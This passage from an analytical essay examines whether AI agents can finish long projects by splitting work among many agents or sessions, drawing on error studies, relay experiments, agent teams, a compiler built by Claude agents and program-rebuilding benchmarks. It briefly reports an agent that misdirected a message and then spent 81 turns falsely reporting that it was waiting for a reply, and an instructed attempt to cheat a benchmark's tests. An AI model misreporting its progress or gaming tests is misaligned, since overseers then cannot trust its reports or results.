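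It is also unclear whether failure rates fall during a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that a curve of success against task length isn't enough to tell. Suppose a set contains easy and hard tasks, and the agent has a constant failure rate on each kind. It fails nearly all the long, hard tasks, so its successes on long tasks are mostly on easy ones, where its failure rate is low. The combined curve then looks as if the agent becomes more reliable as it works, even though it doesn't. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

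Repeated runs of the same task help to separate hard tasks from bad luck. Zhao used them to reanalyse METR's data and found no evidence that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. For some of the strongest models, it appeared to rise instead. But that conclusion holds only if the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one.

### What happens inside a long run

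Zhao tested that condition with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each answer is the starting point for the next. The small open model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same chains continued to 48 steps. A second model showed the same effect on longer chains. Much of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the question, though for Qwen3-8B they added only 144 tokens.

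When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct 24th value and set the remaining 24 steps as a separate task, its error rate fell back to the level of a short task, which is direct evidence that splitting can help. MAKER's error rates also stayed stable as the number of disks grew, since each call handled only one move. The benefit depends on passing a correct value from one piece to the next, so splitting again requires a check.

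A fresh start with incomplete notes can make an agent less likely to succeed. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, analysed 10,664 runs of nine models on tasks such as keeping several account balances up to date. When the models were given only a summary of the current state and the most recent part of the history, their success fell faster with the number of steps than when they were given the full history. A short summary contains everything that matters for the Towers of Hanoi, but an automatic summary of other work may leave out something the agent needs.

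In Mittal's runs, models also rarely recovered from mistakes. The first error typically came about a third of the way through, and accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last. Some of that decline is probably the same error carried forward, because one wrong balance makes later ones wrong too. In another task, agents had to follow a hidden chain of links by inspecting one at a time. Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded with four links but managed 16 links in only 13% of attempts. Most of these models were small or already old, and current ones can do far longer tasks, so these rates are a poor guide to today's agents, though the way errors spread may have changed less.

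*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through 95 failed runs of older multi-agent systems. The error that caused the failure typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something elsewhere in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the evidence. Agents or tools noticed that something was wrong in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error.

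Wang and colleagues separately describe a run that shows how this can happen. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Checking who had received the message would have exposed the mistake.

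The 95 runs cannot show how often agents recover, because Wang and colleagues selected only failures. They also used an AI model to annotate the runs, and people have not independently checked its labels. The locations of the errors still help show when retrying could work. Going back to a saved state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the agents would have restarted with the same fault.

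Newer models have had similar trouble with plans. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, lengthened tasks step by step in more than 3,100 runs of GPT-5 variants and Claude models. As the tasks grew, planning errors and forgotten instructions came to dominate the failures. An agent makes a planning error when, for example, it deletes a database backup before it has finished moving the data. Each command can work as intended, so a checker that tests commands one by one would accept them all.

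## Splitting work among people: relay programming and a ten-year software project

When a chain of agents fails, it is often unclear whether the notes were poor or the model was too weak for the work. Experiments with people partly avoid this problem, because if each person could have done the whole job alone and the chain still fails, the handovers are the likely cause. Long software projects also provide evidence, because engineers join and leave them over many years.

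### Ten minutes each

The research group Ought studied factored cognition, which its *Progress update* (2018) describes as splitting the thinking behind a difficult question into small pieces among people who don't know the big picture. The group's interest came from AI safety. It is easier to train an AI system to imitate ten minutes of a person's work than ten years of it, so some researchers hoped to build capable and trustworthy systems from many short contributions. That could work only if difficult thinking can be split up.

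Ought's main software made people divide each question into a tree of smaller questions. In a side project called Relay, which Buck Shlegeris had suggested, Ought dropped this rule to see how people would choose to divide a problem. A programmer worked on a problem for ten minutes, leaving notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. Then someone who had never seen the work took over.

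The results appear in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Ben Goldhaber, who led the project, and Owain Evans. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles that checks answers automatically. A simple one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a typical problem.

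The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four, working 48 hours in total. A person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, or 13 to 60 hours for all 40. The relay therefore took about as much labour as solo work would have, but solved only a tenth of the problems.

That comparison probably makes handovers look worse than they were. The 48 hours come to about seven turns per problem, and 15 of the 40 chains had five players or fewer, so many simply stopped early. Another chain missed the right answer by 0.00000001. The players were also new to this way of working, and Goldhaber and Evans had no comparison group of people working alone. They concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient.

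The longest chain had 41 players, who spent almost seven hours on one problem and still failed. The program had one wrong line, which nobody found. Players could tell from a rejected answer that something was wrong, but not where. Each player had only ten minutes, which was too short to understand both the problem and a program that dozens of strangers had written.

One player later recalled that some problems came with ten pages of notes and no clear next step, and that reading the notes took the whole ten minutes. The player made the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Players began to label their notes and cross out dead ends, and some spent their turns tidying the document for the next player.

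The extra labour that handovers require depends on how long each worker spends catching up relative to how long they stay. A worker who spends *r* hours of a *T*-hour stint catching up has only *T* − *r* hours for new work. The relay therefore takes *T*/(*T* − *r*) times as much labour as one person who stays throughout.

| Length of stint | Time spent catching up | Labour compared with one person |
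|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | the relay never finishes |
| 10 minutes | 8 minutes | 5 times |
| 80 hours | 40 hours | 2 times |
| 80 hours | 4 hours | 1.05 times |

A relay with ten-minute turns can therefore fail completely, while one with 80-hour turns wastes very little time. But the formula leaves out mistakes that pass from one worker to the next, like the wrong line of code. It also uses a fixed time for catching up, although there is usually more to read as a project goes on.

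### The decomposed time horizon

The same idea came up in 2026, in the discussion of Redwood Research's forecast that AI systems would soon have time horizons of years on easy-to-check software. One commenter suspected that these horizons were so long mainly because the projects were easy to hand over.

Suppose the job is to reimplement an existing program that comes with a large set of tests. A newcomer can pick one failing test, see how the original program behaves, write the missing code and check that the other tests still pass. This might take a few days, and then another newcomer can start on another test. If one engineer would need a year for the whole program, an agent that completes it has done a one-year task by METR's method, even though a relay of people who each stayed for a few days could have completed it too.

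The commenter expected such a relay to make many mistakes in anything the tests didn't cover, and to write poor code that would be hard to maintain. AI systems that copied programs seemed to have roughly these faults. Searching software for security holes also suits a crowd of newcomers, because they can look in different places and then follow up the best leads.

The commenter therefore proposed asking how long each person in the relay would need to stay. An AI system's decomposed time horizon is the longest stint *T* for which it does as well as a relay of people who each work *T* hours before being replaced. In his reply, Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the forecast, specified that the AI system must have a 50% chance of matching the relay, and that the relay may use up to about 100 times the labour the task would normally take. He thought it reasonably likely that systems with ordinary horizons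 of months or more on this kind of software would have decomposed horizons of only a few days.

Without a limit on labour, the measure would mean little, because an unlimited crowd could complete almost any easy-to-check task in very short stints, if only by trying one change after another until the tests passed. Greenblatt also wanted a realistic comparison, since his forecast concerned AI systems that cost between 1% and 100% of what people would charge for the same task. The limit is still generous. If a project normally takes 2,000 hours, the relay may use 200,000, or 5,000 people working a week each. By the formula above, they could spend up to 99% of every stint catching up and still finish.

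A value of one week would therefore matter more on the new measure than on METR's. A one-week decomposed horizon means an even chance of matching what those 5,000 people could do with a project that takes one person a year, whereas on METR's measure one week means an even chance of finishing one person's week of work. Greenblatt thought that an AI system with a one-week decomposed horizon could speed up AI research a lot. He was "pretty uncertain" how much a company could achieve with far more labour if it also had to split the work so finely. Extra labour can make up for slow handovers, but it can't help if the work requires an understanding that no newcomer could gain in a week.

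The commenter agreed that even the short horizons of early 2026 could have a large effect, but thought it would be uneven, with the largest gains on work that splits easily. People would also stay closely involved for longer, because the AI systems would learn little on the job. Another participant in the Redwood Research discussion expected AI to bring forward improvements that people could have made within two years anyway, but to make little difference to those 15 years away.

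The decomposed time horizon differs from team time, the calendar time a large team needs. In a long calculation where each step starts from the previous answer, a worker can take over at any point by reading one number, so a relay with very short stints would succeed. But a large team would finish no sooner than one person, because nobody can start a step before the previous one is done. For Cotra's argument, easy handovers are enough to make a project possible, and dividing it among many agents at once only makes it faster.

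### Writely and Scalyr

Steve Newman, a software engineer who helped create Google Docs, doubts that large projects are made of small ones in the way the argument requires. His autumn 2025 essay in Second Thoughts, *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, compares two projects from his career. It also offers an answer to Kokotajlo, who found it hard to think of skills that a very long project requires but a somewhat shorter one does not.

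The smaller project was Writely, which later became Google Docs. In 2005 Newman and two friends built the first version in about four months, or one person-year of work. Newman wrote the server that stored the documents, Claudia Carpenter made the toolbar and other controls, and Sam Schillace built the web page that connected everything. Some of the work was technically difficult, such as keeping a document consistent while several people edited it. But each of them could hold the whole system in their head, and they dealt with problems as they came up.

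The larger project was Scalyr, a company Newman founded in 2011. Over ten years, a team that grew to dozens of engineers put roughly 100 person-years into a system for searching the records that large web applications keep of their activity. Newman writes that he could not have done this in 2005, because he relied on what he later learned from large projects at Google and from Scalyr itself.

The system ran on thousands of servers, so repairing faults one at a time would have overwhelmed the engineers. They had to recognise when many faults had a common cause and find one safe change that would remove them all. Each search also had to spread across the servers and return combined results in a fraction of a second, and a seemingly minor change to the code could slow everything down. To find the cause of a slowdown, the engineers needed detailed measurements, but measuring everything would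 have produced more data than they could handle, so they had to know which few points in the system to measure.

The company also had to change direction halfway through, after its largest customer left and it struggled to find new ones. After months of discussion, the team decided that its real advantage was processing large amounts of data quickly and cheaply, which had been a minor detail of the original idea. The engineers then spent several years rebuilding parts of the system around that advantage, work that no task list written in 2011 would have included.

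Newman's main objection is that people learn from doing each piece of a project, and that this learning can't happen if a separate agent does each piece and the scaffold then discards its memory. An engineer who finishes one part of a program understands the problem slightly better and may have found a useful way to test similar code. Some of what the engineer learns is only a faint hint that something about the design is wrong, but twenty such hints from different parts of the project may eventually persuade the engineer to rethink the whole approach.

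Better notes would solve only part of this problem. A worker can write down a testing trick, but may not think a faint hint worth mentioning, and no single worker in a relay would collect all twenty. But some of Newman's examples do start from written records, such as reading a report of the past month's faults and seeing the pattern behind them. An agent could read that report and every earlier one. It might still lack the judgment Newman gained from years of working on the system, and we can't tell from his essay how much of that judgment could be written down.

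Newman also forecast when AI systems would be able to do a project of 100 person-years, treating it as a single task. Starting from a two-hour horizon that doubled every seven months, he calculated that they would reach such projects around the beginning of 2035 and need a few more years for full competence. Progress has since been much faster, and at the November 2026 rate they would reach such projects in the middle of 2030. Even if Newman is completely right that large projects can't be split up, that would now delay automation by years rather than decades.

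### Brooks's law

Software engineers have known since at least the 1970s that dividing work among people creates extra work. Fred Brooks's 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month* is best known for Brooks's law, which holds that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The newcomers need training, which takes time from the people who already understand the project, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed.

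If every pair of people in a group of *n* may need to talk, the number of possible links is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Five people have 10 possible links between them, ten people have 45 and 100 people have 4,950, so making a team ten times as large creates roughly 100 times as many links. These are upper limits, because few people on a large project talk to everyone else. Managers reduce the number further. If 99 people report to one manager and never talk to each other, there are only 99 links, but the project then depends on how much the manager can follow.

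Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, looked for a similar effect in AI agents. They had teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications such as an online shop and a library catalogue. The amount of text processed per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams, as one would expect if coordination took up a growing share of the work. The measure ignores quality, so it doesn't show that eight agents do the best work, and the total amount of text rose with every increase in team size. Wu and colleagues then tried an arrangement Brooks had recommended, with specialised roles around a central coordinator. It matched existing systems on quality and the amount of text, but took longer.

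### What might be different for agents

Agents avoid some of the overhead that Brooks described. A company doesn't have to recruit them, and because they are cheap and patient, it may be willing to accept Cotra's two months of planning for a six-month project.

AI systems could also catch up much faster than people. Greenblatt, whose own scaffold mostly works by splitting up tasks, thinks they are already extremely good, compared with people, at absorbing a complicated situation if somebody has written it down reasonably clearly. He expects they may soon be better than people at leaving notes for each other too. A player in Ought's relay needed ten minutes to read ten pages, which an agent can read in seconds. If catching up takes almost no time, even short stints waste little labour.

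An agent's work also leaves a fuller record than a person's. People who leave a company take most of what they know with them, but almost everything an agent reads and writes is text, so a company can keep all of it and even reload it later to ask why the agent made a particular choice. This partly answers Newman, since the faint hints may still be in the record. But another agent has to find them among thousands of pages, and a summary could easily leave them out. In Mittal's experiments, models did worse with a summary of the earlier work than with the full history.

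AI research projects may also be smaller than Newman's example suggests. One reader of the essay, who researches language models, replied that the average project takes three or four months, and that even major ones rarely take more than nine. The reader expected that by 2028 AI systems could automate medium-sized projects, meaning those that would occupy two or three researchers for three to six months.

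Such a project takes 6 to 18 person-months, or about 1,000 to 3,000 hours, which is close to Writely's 2,000 hours and far less than Scalyr's 200,000. The project would split into roughly 13 to 38 pieces of 80 hours each. Even if it couldn't be split, 50% horizons would reach this range between about April and October 2028 at their current growth rate, which agrees with the reader's guess.

But a company's researchers also depend on large shared systems for training and testing, which may have much more in common with Scalyr, and somebody has to decide which projects to start. These systems are growing too. Newman quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert on post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Lambert says that whole teams now have to coordinate their work on data and methods in processes that one or two people used to manage. His own job had shifted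 from ordinary research towards predicting what would hold other people up. If that is typical, AI systems could take over many individual projects while people still had to fit them together.

### Single agents against teams

Controlled experiments can show how much the effect of splitting work depends on the kind of work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations. Team members worked separately, talked to each other, reported to a coordinator, or both reported to a coordinator and talked to each other. Single agents and teams had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget.

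Teams with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis. Work like this is fairly easy to divide, since one agent can look into a company's sales while another studies its costs. On a planning game, where each step limits what can come next, every kind of team did 39 to 70% worse than a single agent. These are relative changes, so a 70% fall would mean a drop from 50 points to 15, for example.

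Errors multiplied about 17-fold when agents worked separately, but only about fourfold when a coordinator checked their work before combining it. Adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks, which suggests that teams will become less useful on any given task as models improve.

The equal budgets make this a fair comparison of team structures but a harsh test of Cotra's argument. Cotra assumes that labour is cheap, and Greenblatt's relay may use 100 times the normal amount of it, whereas each team member here had only part of the single agent's budget. Kim and colleagues attribute some of the losses to this split. The patterns are also loose, since the statistical model behind them accounts for only 37% of the variation in performance. It did, however, correctly predict the best kind of team for 87% of unseen configurations.

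With a larger budget, splitting a task can help even when the pieces are done one after another. In *OneDayAgent*, Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave the same model 104 everyday tasks, such as researching a topic and turning it into a report. In some versions, the scaffold split each task into at most six steps and passed on only the results of each step.

| Version | Average score | Average time |
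|---|---|---|
| Neither splitting nor checking | 0.771 | 28 minutes |
| Splitting only | 0.804 | 38 minutes |
| Checking and repairing the final result only | 0.804 | 30 minutes |
| Both | 0.821 | 54 minutes |

Checking the final result improved the score as much as splitting the work did, and took about a fifth of the extra time. The tasks were also short enough for one agent to do alone, so splitting them could improve little.

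When a team has a larger budget than a single agent, it can win just by making more attempts. *PACE* (2026) points out that comparing a team with one attempt by a single agent mixes this advantage with any benefit from communication. A fairer test lets the single agent try again until it has used the same budget as the team.

*AgentRadio* (2026) includes such a test on long tasks. One Claude Opus 4.6 agent solved about 32% of the tasks. Taking the best of six independent attempts raised this to 37.9%. Dividing each task among several agents did about as well, for less than a third of the cost. Four agents that negotiated their plans and kept track of each other's progress solved 62.1%, at nearly the same cost as the six attempts. Most of the gain therefore came from sharing information during the work, which a single handover at the end of each piece would not allow.

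This kind of coordination is expensive compared with a single attempt, but not compared with Greenblatt's limit. The team of agents in *AgentRadio* cost about six times as much as one agent. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) also found that teams did better than single agents on difficult, long software tasks, and that they cost three to seven times as much. In these teams, a lead agent assigned work to the others. Mixing different models saved money. One mixed team of 17 agents came within 1.4 points of a strong team of five and cost 70% less.

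Larger teams are not always better, but teams can do better than agents working alone. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a small open model on 12 tasks that a program could score, including speeding up code and writing a formal mathematical proof. Each agent had 12 hours. Team members could post their findings on a shared forum, but nobody assigned them work. The best of ten separate teams of ten agents beat the best of 100 lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. On the proof, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best lone agent scored 19.0.

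The researchers explain this with a simple formula. If scores follow a bell curve with average *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the expected best of *N* attempts is

$$\mu + a_N\,\sigma$$

Here *a<sub>N</sub>* is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0 for one attempt, about 1.54 for ten and about 2.51 for 100. On a machine-learning task, the formula gives these results:

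| How 100 agents work | Average score | Standard deviation | Attempts | Expected best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 52.1 | 11.8 | 100 | 82 |
| In teams of ten | 79.0 | 8.5 | 10 | 92 |

Going from 100 attempts to ten lowers the best result relatively little, while sharing discoveries raises the average by a lot. A single team of 100 has only one attempt, so it can gain only from a higher average. On the four tasks where Wang, Chen and colleagues tried teams that large, the average fell when the team grew from 64 agents to 100, and ten teams of ten did 8 to 30% better than one team of 100. Brooks's formula gives a possible reason, since ten teams of ten have a total of 450 possible links between teammates and one team of 100 has 4,950.

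In the same experiment, teams with a manager agent that assigned the work did worse than teams without one, which counts somewhat against Cotra's picture of manager agents dividing up a project. But the model was small, and an automatic score already showed every agent which ideas were working, so a manager had little to add. At Scalyr, by contrast, it took years to find out whether changing direction had been right.

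## Compilers, browsers and copied programs built by groups of agents

The strongest evidence that agents can complete long projects in pieces comes from software that would take people months or years to write. In early 2026 Anthropic reported that a group of its agents had written a compiler, and Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reported that a group of its agents had written a web browser.

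### Anthropic's C compiler

A compiler translates the code programmers write into instructions a processor can run. The Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how he asked 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler for the language C that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The agents had no internet access and could use no outside code except the standard library of Rust, the language they wrote in.

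In two weeks the agents produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build a working kernel for three families of processor. It passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, and it can compile the video game Doom. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000, which Carlini says is a fraction of what it would have cost him to write the compiler himself.

Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and claimed a job by adding a text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same job, the software that synchronized the copies made the second agent choose another. An agent that finished a job merged the other agents' changes into its copy, sent the result back and deleted its claim. There was no manager agent, and each agent usually picked whatever seemed the most obvious next problem. A few had standing duties, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation.

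After each session, a simple loop started a new one with no memory of the earlier work, so each new session had to rely on the code, notes and progress files that previous agents had left. Sixteen agents working day and night for two weeks put in about 5,400 hours over nearly 2,000 sessions, so the average session lasted less than three hours. Work on the compiler continued through all of these handovers, whereas the longest chain in Ought's relay failed after 41 players. Agents read notes much faster than people do, and they also had better information about their mistakes. Ought's players learned from a rejected answer only that something was wrong, while a failed compiler test identifies a particular piece of C code that the compiler handles badly.

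Carlini spent most of his own effort on these tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He collected good test suites, watched for mistakes the agents were making and wrote new tests to catch them. He kept the test reports short so that they wouldn't fill the agents' limited working memory. Because the agents would spend hours running tests, he added an option to run only 1% or 10% of them. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so he set up automatic checks that blocked such changes.

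The 16 agents got stuck when they tried to compile the Linux kernel. Until then, there were hundreds of failing tests, and each agent could work on a different one. Compiling the kernel was a single large job, so all the agents hit the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's changes.

Carlini used GCC, a well-established C compiler, to help the agents make progress again. He wrote a test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel didn't work, the fault had to involve the files compiled with the agents' compiler, and an agent could narrow it down by compiling some of those with GCC instead. Different agents could then look for different faults in different files.

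A single agent might have worked through the kernel's faults one after another, so the new test mainly restored the advantage of having 16 agents. Cotra's argument requires agents to split projects without help, but here a person had to divide the job at the hardest point. The method also required a compiler that already worked.

The finished compiler has several faults:

- Its output is less efficient than GCC's with all of GCC's optimisations switched off.
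- It can't compile every project, so it isn't yet a full replacement for an ordinary compiler.
- Its assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, so Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration.
- It can't produce compact enough code for one early stage of starting Linux on a PC. Linux allows 32 kilobytes and the compiler needed more than 60, so it calls GCC for that stage.

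Carlini tried hard to get the agents to fix several of these problems but only partly succeeded, because fixes and new features often broke something else.

Chris Lattner, who created the Swift language and the widely used LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026). He mainly concluded that AI is automating software implementation, which makes design and long-term maintenance more important.

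### Cursor's browser

Cursor's browser, FastRender, was a larger project. Hundreds of agents worked on it at once and wrote more than a million lines of code in about a week, according to Cursor's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Fortune (2026) said the project could take a human team months.

Cursor tried several ways of organising its agents before finding one that worked. According to Plushcap's *Towards self-driving codebases*, a summary of a later post by Cursor, the company first gave the browser to a single agent, but the job was too big for it. The company also tried a group without managers, because its engineers thought planning ahead would be too rigid. These agents coordinated through shared files and used locks to claim work, much as Carlini's agents did.

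ZenML, which keeps a database of AI engineering projects, gives two reasons why the group without managers failed. The locks became a bottleneck, since agents have to wait while another agent holds something they need. The agents also became risk-averse, a serious problem when nobody assigns the hard jobs.

Cursor then introduced a hierarchy, which Willison (2026) describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Planner agents created tasks with help from sub-planners, and worker agents carried them out. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether the project was finished. This structure is close to Cotra's picture of managers and workers.

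Carlini's agents may have managed without planners because there were only 16 of them and they could use the failing tests as a list of jobs. Cursor had to keep many more agents from interfering with each other's work. Wang, Chen and colleagues' teams, which had an automatic score to guide them, also did better without a manager. Planners are probably most useful when a project doesn't come with tests or a score to guide the agents.

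The browser took far more computation than the compiler. Carlini's agents processed about 2.1 billion tokens, or roughly 21,000 for each line of the compiler. Cursor's agents used trillions. Even one trillion would be about a million for each line of the browser, nearly 50 times as many as for the compiler. At Carlini's average price, a trillion tokens would cost about $9 million. Cursor may have paid much less, because providers usually charge less for text that a model has already processed.

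A million lines of code also don't necessarily make a good browser. Carlini found that agents often rewrite functions that already exist elsewhere in the program, which makes it longer but no more capable. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra groups the browser with the compiler and a large video game that agents converted to run on another system. She writes that agents did this kind of work "not perfectly, but better than most people expected".

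The models also had trouble staying on course. Cursor's *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* reports that they failed "in predictable ways" on long tasks during the browser experiment. Cursor built a new scaffold to deal with these failures and later offered a version of it to customers.

### Existing programs rebuilt by one agent

The compiler and the browser were single demonstrations, and the companies that ran them sell AI for programming. *MirrorCode*, which the research institute Epoch AI developed with METR, is a more systematic test. An agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The 25 programs range from small utilities to tools for biology and cryptography.

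The agent can read the program's documentation, run the original with any input and see the output, and it gets some example tests. To pass, its version must give exactly the same output as the original on every test, including hidden ones, which make up 34% of the total on average. The hidden tests prevent an agent from passing by storing the right answers. To check the rules, Epoch AI told an agent to cheat, and it couldn't.

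Only one agent works on each program, in a simple scaffold. When its record of the work becomes too long for the model to process, the scaffold condenses the record and the agent continues. A long run therefore includes something like a handover, but nobody divides the project among several agents.

When Epoch AI launched the benchmark in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 32%. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that the leading models of a year earlier would have solved about 30%. All the models reliably rebuilt the small programs, but none completely rebuilt any of the largest. Even failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests.

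One success was gotree, a biology program with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it without AI. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. Its version nearly matched the original, but even the best attempts failed one of the 2,001 tests, so none counts as solved under the strict rule. An agent spent 19 days and $2,600 on one of the largest programs, evidently without a perfect result.

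Epoch AI's current leaderboard leaves out the small programs and gives each attempt up to seven days and 10 billion tokens, so its scores aren't comparable with the 56%.

All but three of the programs are public, so the models may have seen their code during training. However, agents rebuilt several programs that they showed no sign of having memorised and failed to rebuild others that they apparently had memorised. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation may have helped but doesn't explain most of the results.

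A reader of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) objected that the programs are mostly collections of standard functions with little overall design. A program like gotree may be easier to build than its length suggests, because an agent can add one command at a time. This makes gotree weaker evidence about projects like Scalyr, where a small change in one part could slow the whole system. It is still a good example of long work that splits into short pieces, although the same agent does all of them.

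Agents were rebuilding some much larger programs by August 2026. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* describes a similar benchmark of 200 programs that Meta released in May. The original rules give an agent six hours and a thousand steps to rebuild a program, and its version must pass every test. According to the AI newsletter The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to August 13, 2026* (2026), Claude Opus 5 completely rebuilt nine of the programs, including the database SQLite and the video and sound converter FFmpeg. The previous best was at most two. Nine is less than 5% of the total, but SQLite and FFmpeg are among the largest programs in the set.

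### Greenblatt's two large projects

In early 2026, Greenblatt ran his own experiments on easy-to-check software tasks. He chose two projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 person-years. He spent an hour or two writing guidance on what to build, which measurements to use and which tools the agents should rely on. He could reuse much of it for other tasks.

In the Redwood Research post containing his forecast, Greenblatt reports that the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on these projects. In one project, the agents matched or nearly matched a large commercial program in some respects, but their version was buggy and lacked some features. The other project produced a program that was impressive but mostly worse than the best free one of its kind. The code was poor in both. Changing the instructions and the scaffold's settings made surprisingly little difference.

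The agents therefore did at most about a third of the work that Greenblatt thought the projects required, and possibly less than 1%. Other people can't check these estimates, because he didn't name the programs. The agents also often chose the wrong priorities and stopped before trying any serious improvements, so he had to remind them what to measure, tell them to continue and ask them to clean up the code. He thought 15 minutes of advice from a person each day would help a lot, because many of the mistakes were obvious even to someone who barely knew the project.

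Greenblatt used these runs, the C compiler and some other results to estimate the time horizon on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. As of 1 March 2026, he put the 50% horizon between a month and several years, given a budget similar to the cost of human labor. This was about 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, and he thought a factor well above 100 was plausible. He had previously expected a factor of about four.

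These figures roughly agree with METR's measurement of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty times 12 hours is 240 hours, or six working weeks, near the bottom of his range. A hundred times is 1,200 hours, or about seven working months.

Greenblatt thought the 90% horizon was much shorter. He expected the 50% horizon to reach years or decades by the end of 2026, but the 90% horizon to be hours or days even then.

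Agents that failed randomly at a constant rate would show a much smaller gap between their 50% and 90% horizons. Ord's original formula gives a 90% horizon of about 600 hours for an agent with a 50% horizon of two years (4,000 hours). Greenblatt attributes most of the difference to the tasks. Agents can finish some enormous projects but fail on certain small ones, much as GPT-5 always failed on some of METR's tasks and always solved others.

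### How testing keeps errors from adding up

According to Greenblatt, agents do so well on these projects because they can build a set of tests and then keep improving the program until it passes them. If an agent makes a bad decision, a test fails and an agent can fix the mistake in a later attempt. Several agents can also write tests independently, so they are less likely to all overlook the same fault. This works best when good tests are easy to write and take little compute to run, and when the agent can improve the program in small steps.

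A simple model shows why the length of the project then matters less. Suppose a program starts with *N* faults or missing features. Each change by an agent fixes one of them with probability *f*, and it introduces *g* new faults on average. The expected number of changes before none are left is

$$\frac{N}{f-g}$$

as long as *f* is greater than *g*. For a program with 1,000 faults, this gives:

| Chance that a change fixes a fault (*f*) | New faults per change (*g*) | Changes needed |
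|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 | 2,500 |
| 20% | 0.1 | 10,000 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 10,000 |
| 50% | 0.49 | 100,000 |
| 50% | 0.6 | the faults keep increasing |

Doubling the number of faults only doubles the work. If every piece had to be right the first time, doubling the number of pieces would cut a 10% chance of success to 1%. An agent that fixes a fault in one change out of five can still finish if it introduces new faults less often than that. Its time horizon is then limited by its budget instead of its reliability. Greenblatt similarly expects horizons on these tasks to grow faster than exponentially once agents are good enough at noticing and correcting their mistakes.

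The model may also explain why the compiler stopped improving. As a program grows, more of its parts depend on each other, so each change is more likely to break something. When *g* approaches *f*, agents can keep working without making much progress, much as Carlini saw at the end. His automatic checks helped by rejecting changes that broke existing tests, but such checks only catch faults that somebody has written a test for.

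### What the projects have in common

Each of these programs had an unusually precise specification. C and the languages of the web have published standards, and the original programs in MirrorCode and ProgramBench show exactly what the copies should do. Tests for such programs are easy to run. The main ideas were also well known, since people had already built many compilers and browsers. Greenblatt found agents especially good at making replacements for existing software.

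Other kinds of software are harder to build by repeated small improvements. Greenblatt's examples are programs that rely on difficult algorithms, and systems whose parts run at the same time on many computers. Scalyr was of the second kind. Much of AI research isn't easy to check either.

Agents do worse when people judge the code as well as its output. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tests whether agents can make changes that the maintainers of open-source projects would accept. The maintainers wrote the criteria, which cover design and thoroughness as well as correct behaviour. A solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero. The model solutions change 89% more lines of code on average than those in version 1.1.

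| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |

Version 2.0 also has stricter standards, so the larger changes may not account for the whole drop. Cognition, which sells its own coding agent, Devin, reports that models still struggle to work out what users want, respect unstated limits and foresee the long-term effects of a change. A test suite for a copied program hardly measures these abilities. Even the newest models have similar weaknesses in ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI and found that none met the standard the institute expects of its employees.

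### Splitting, training or testing

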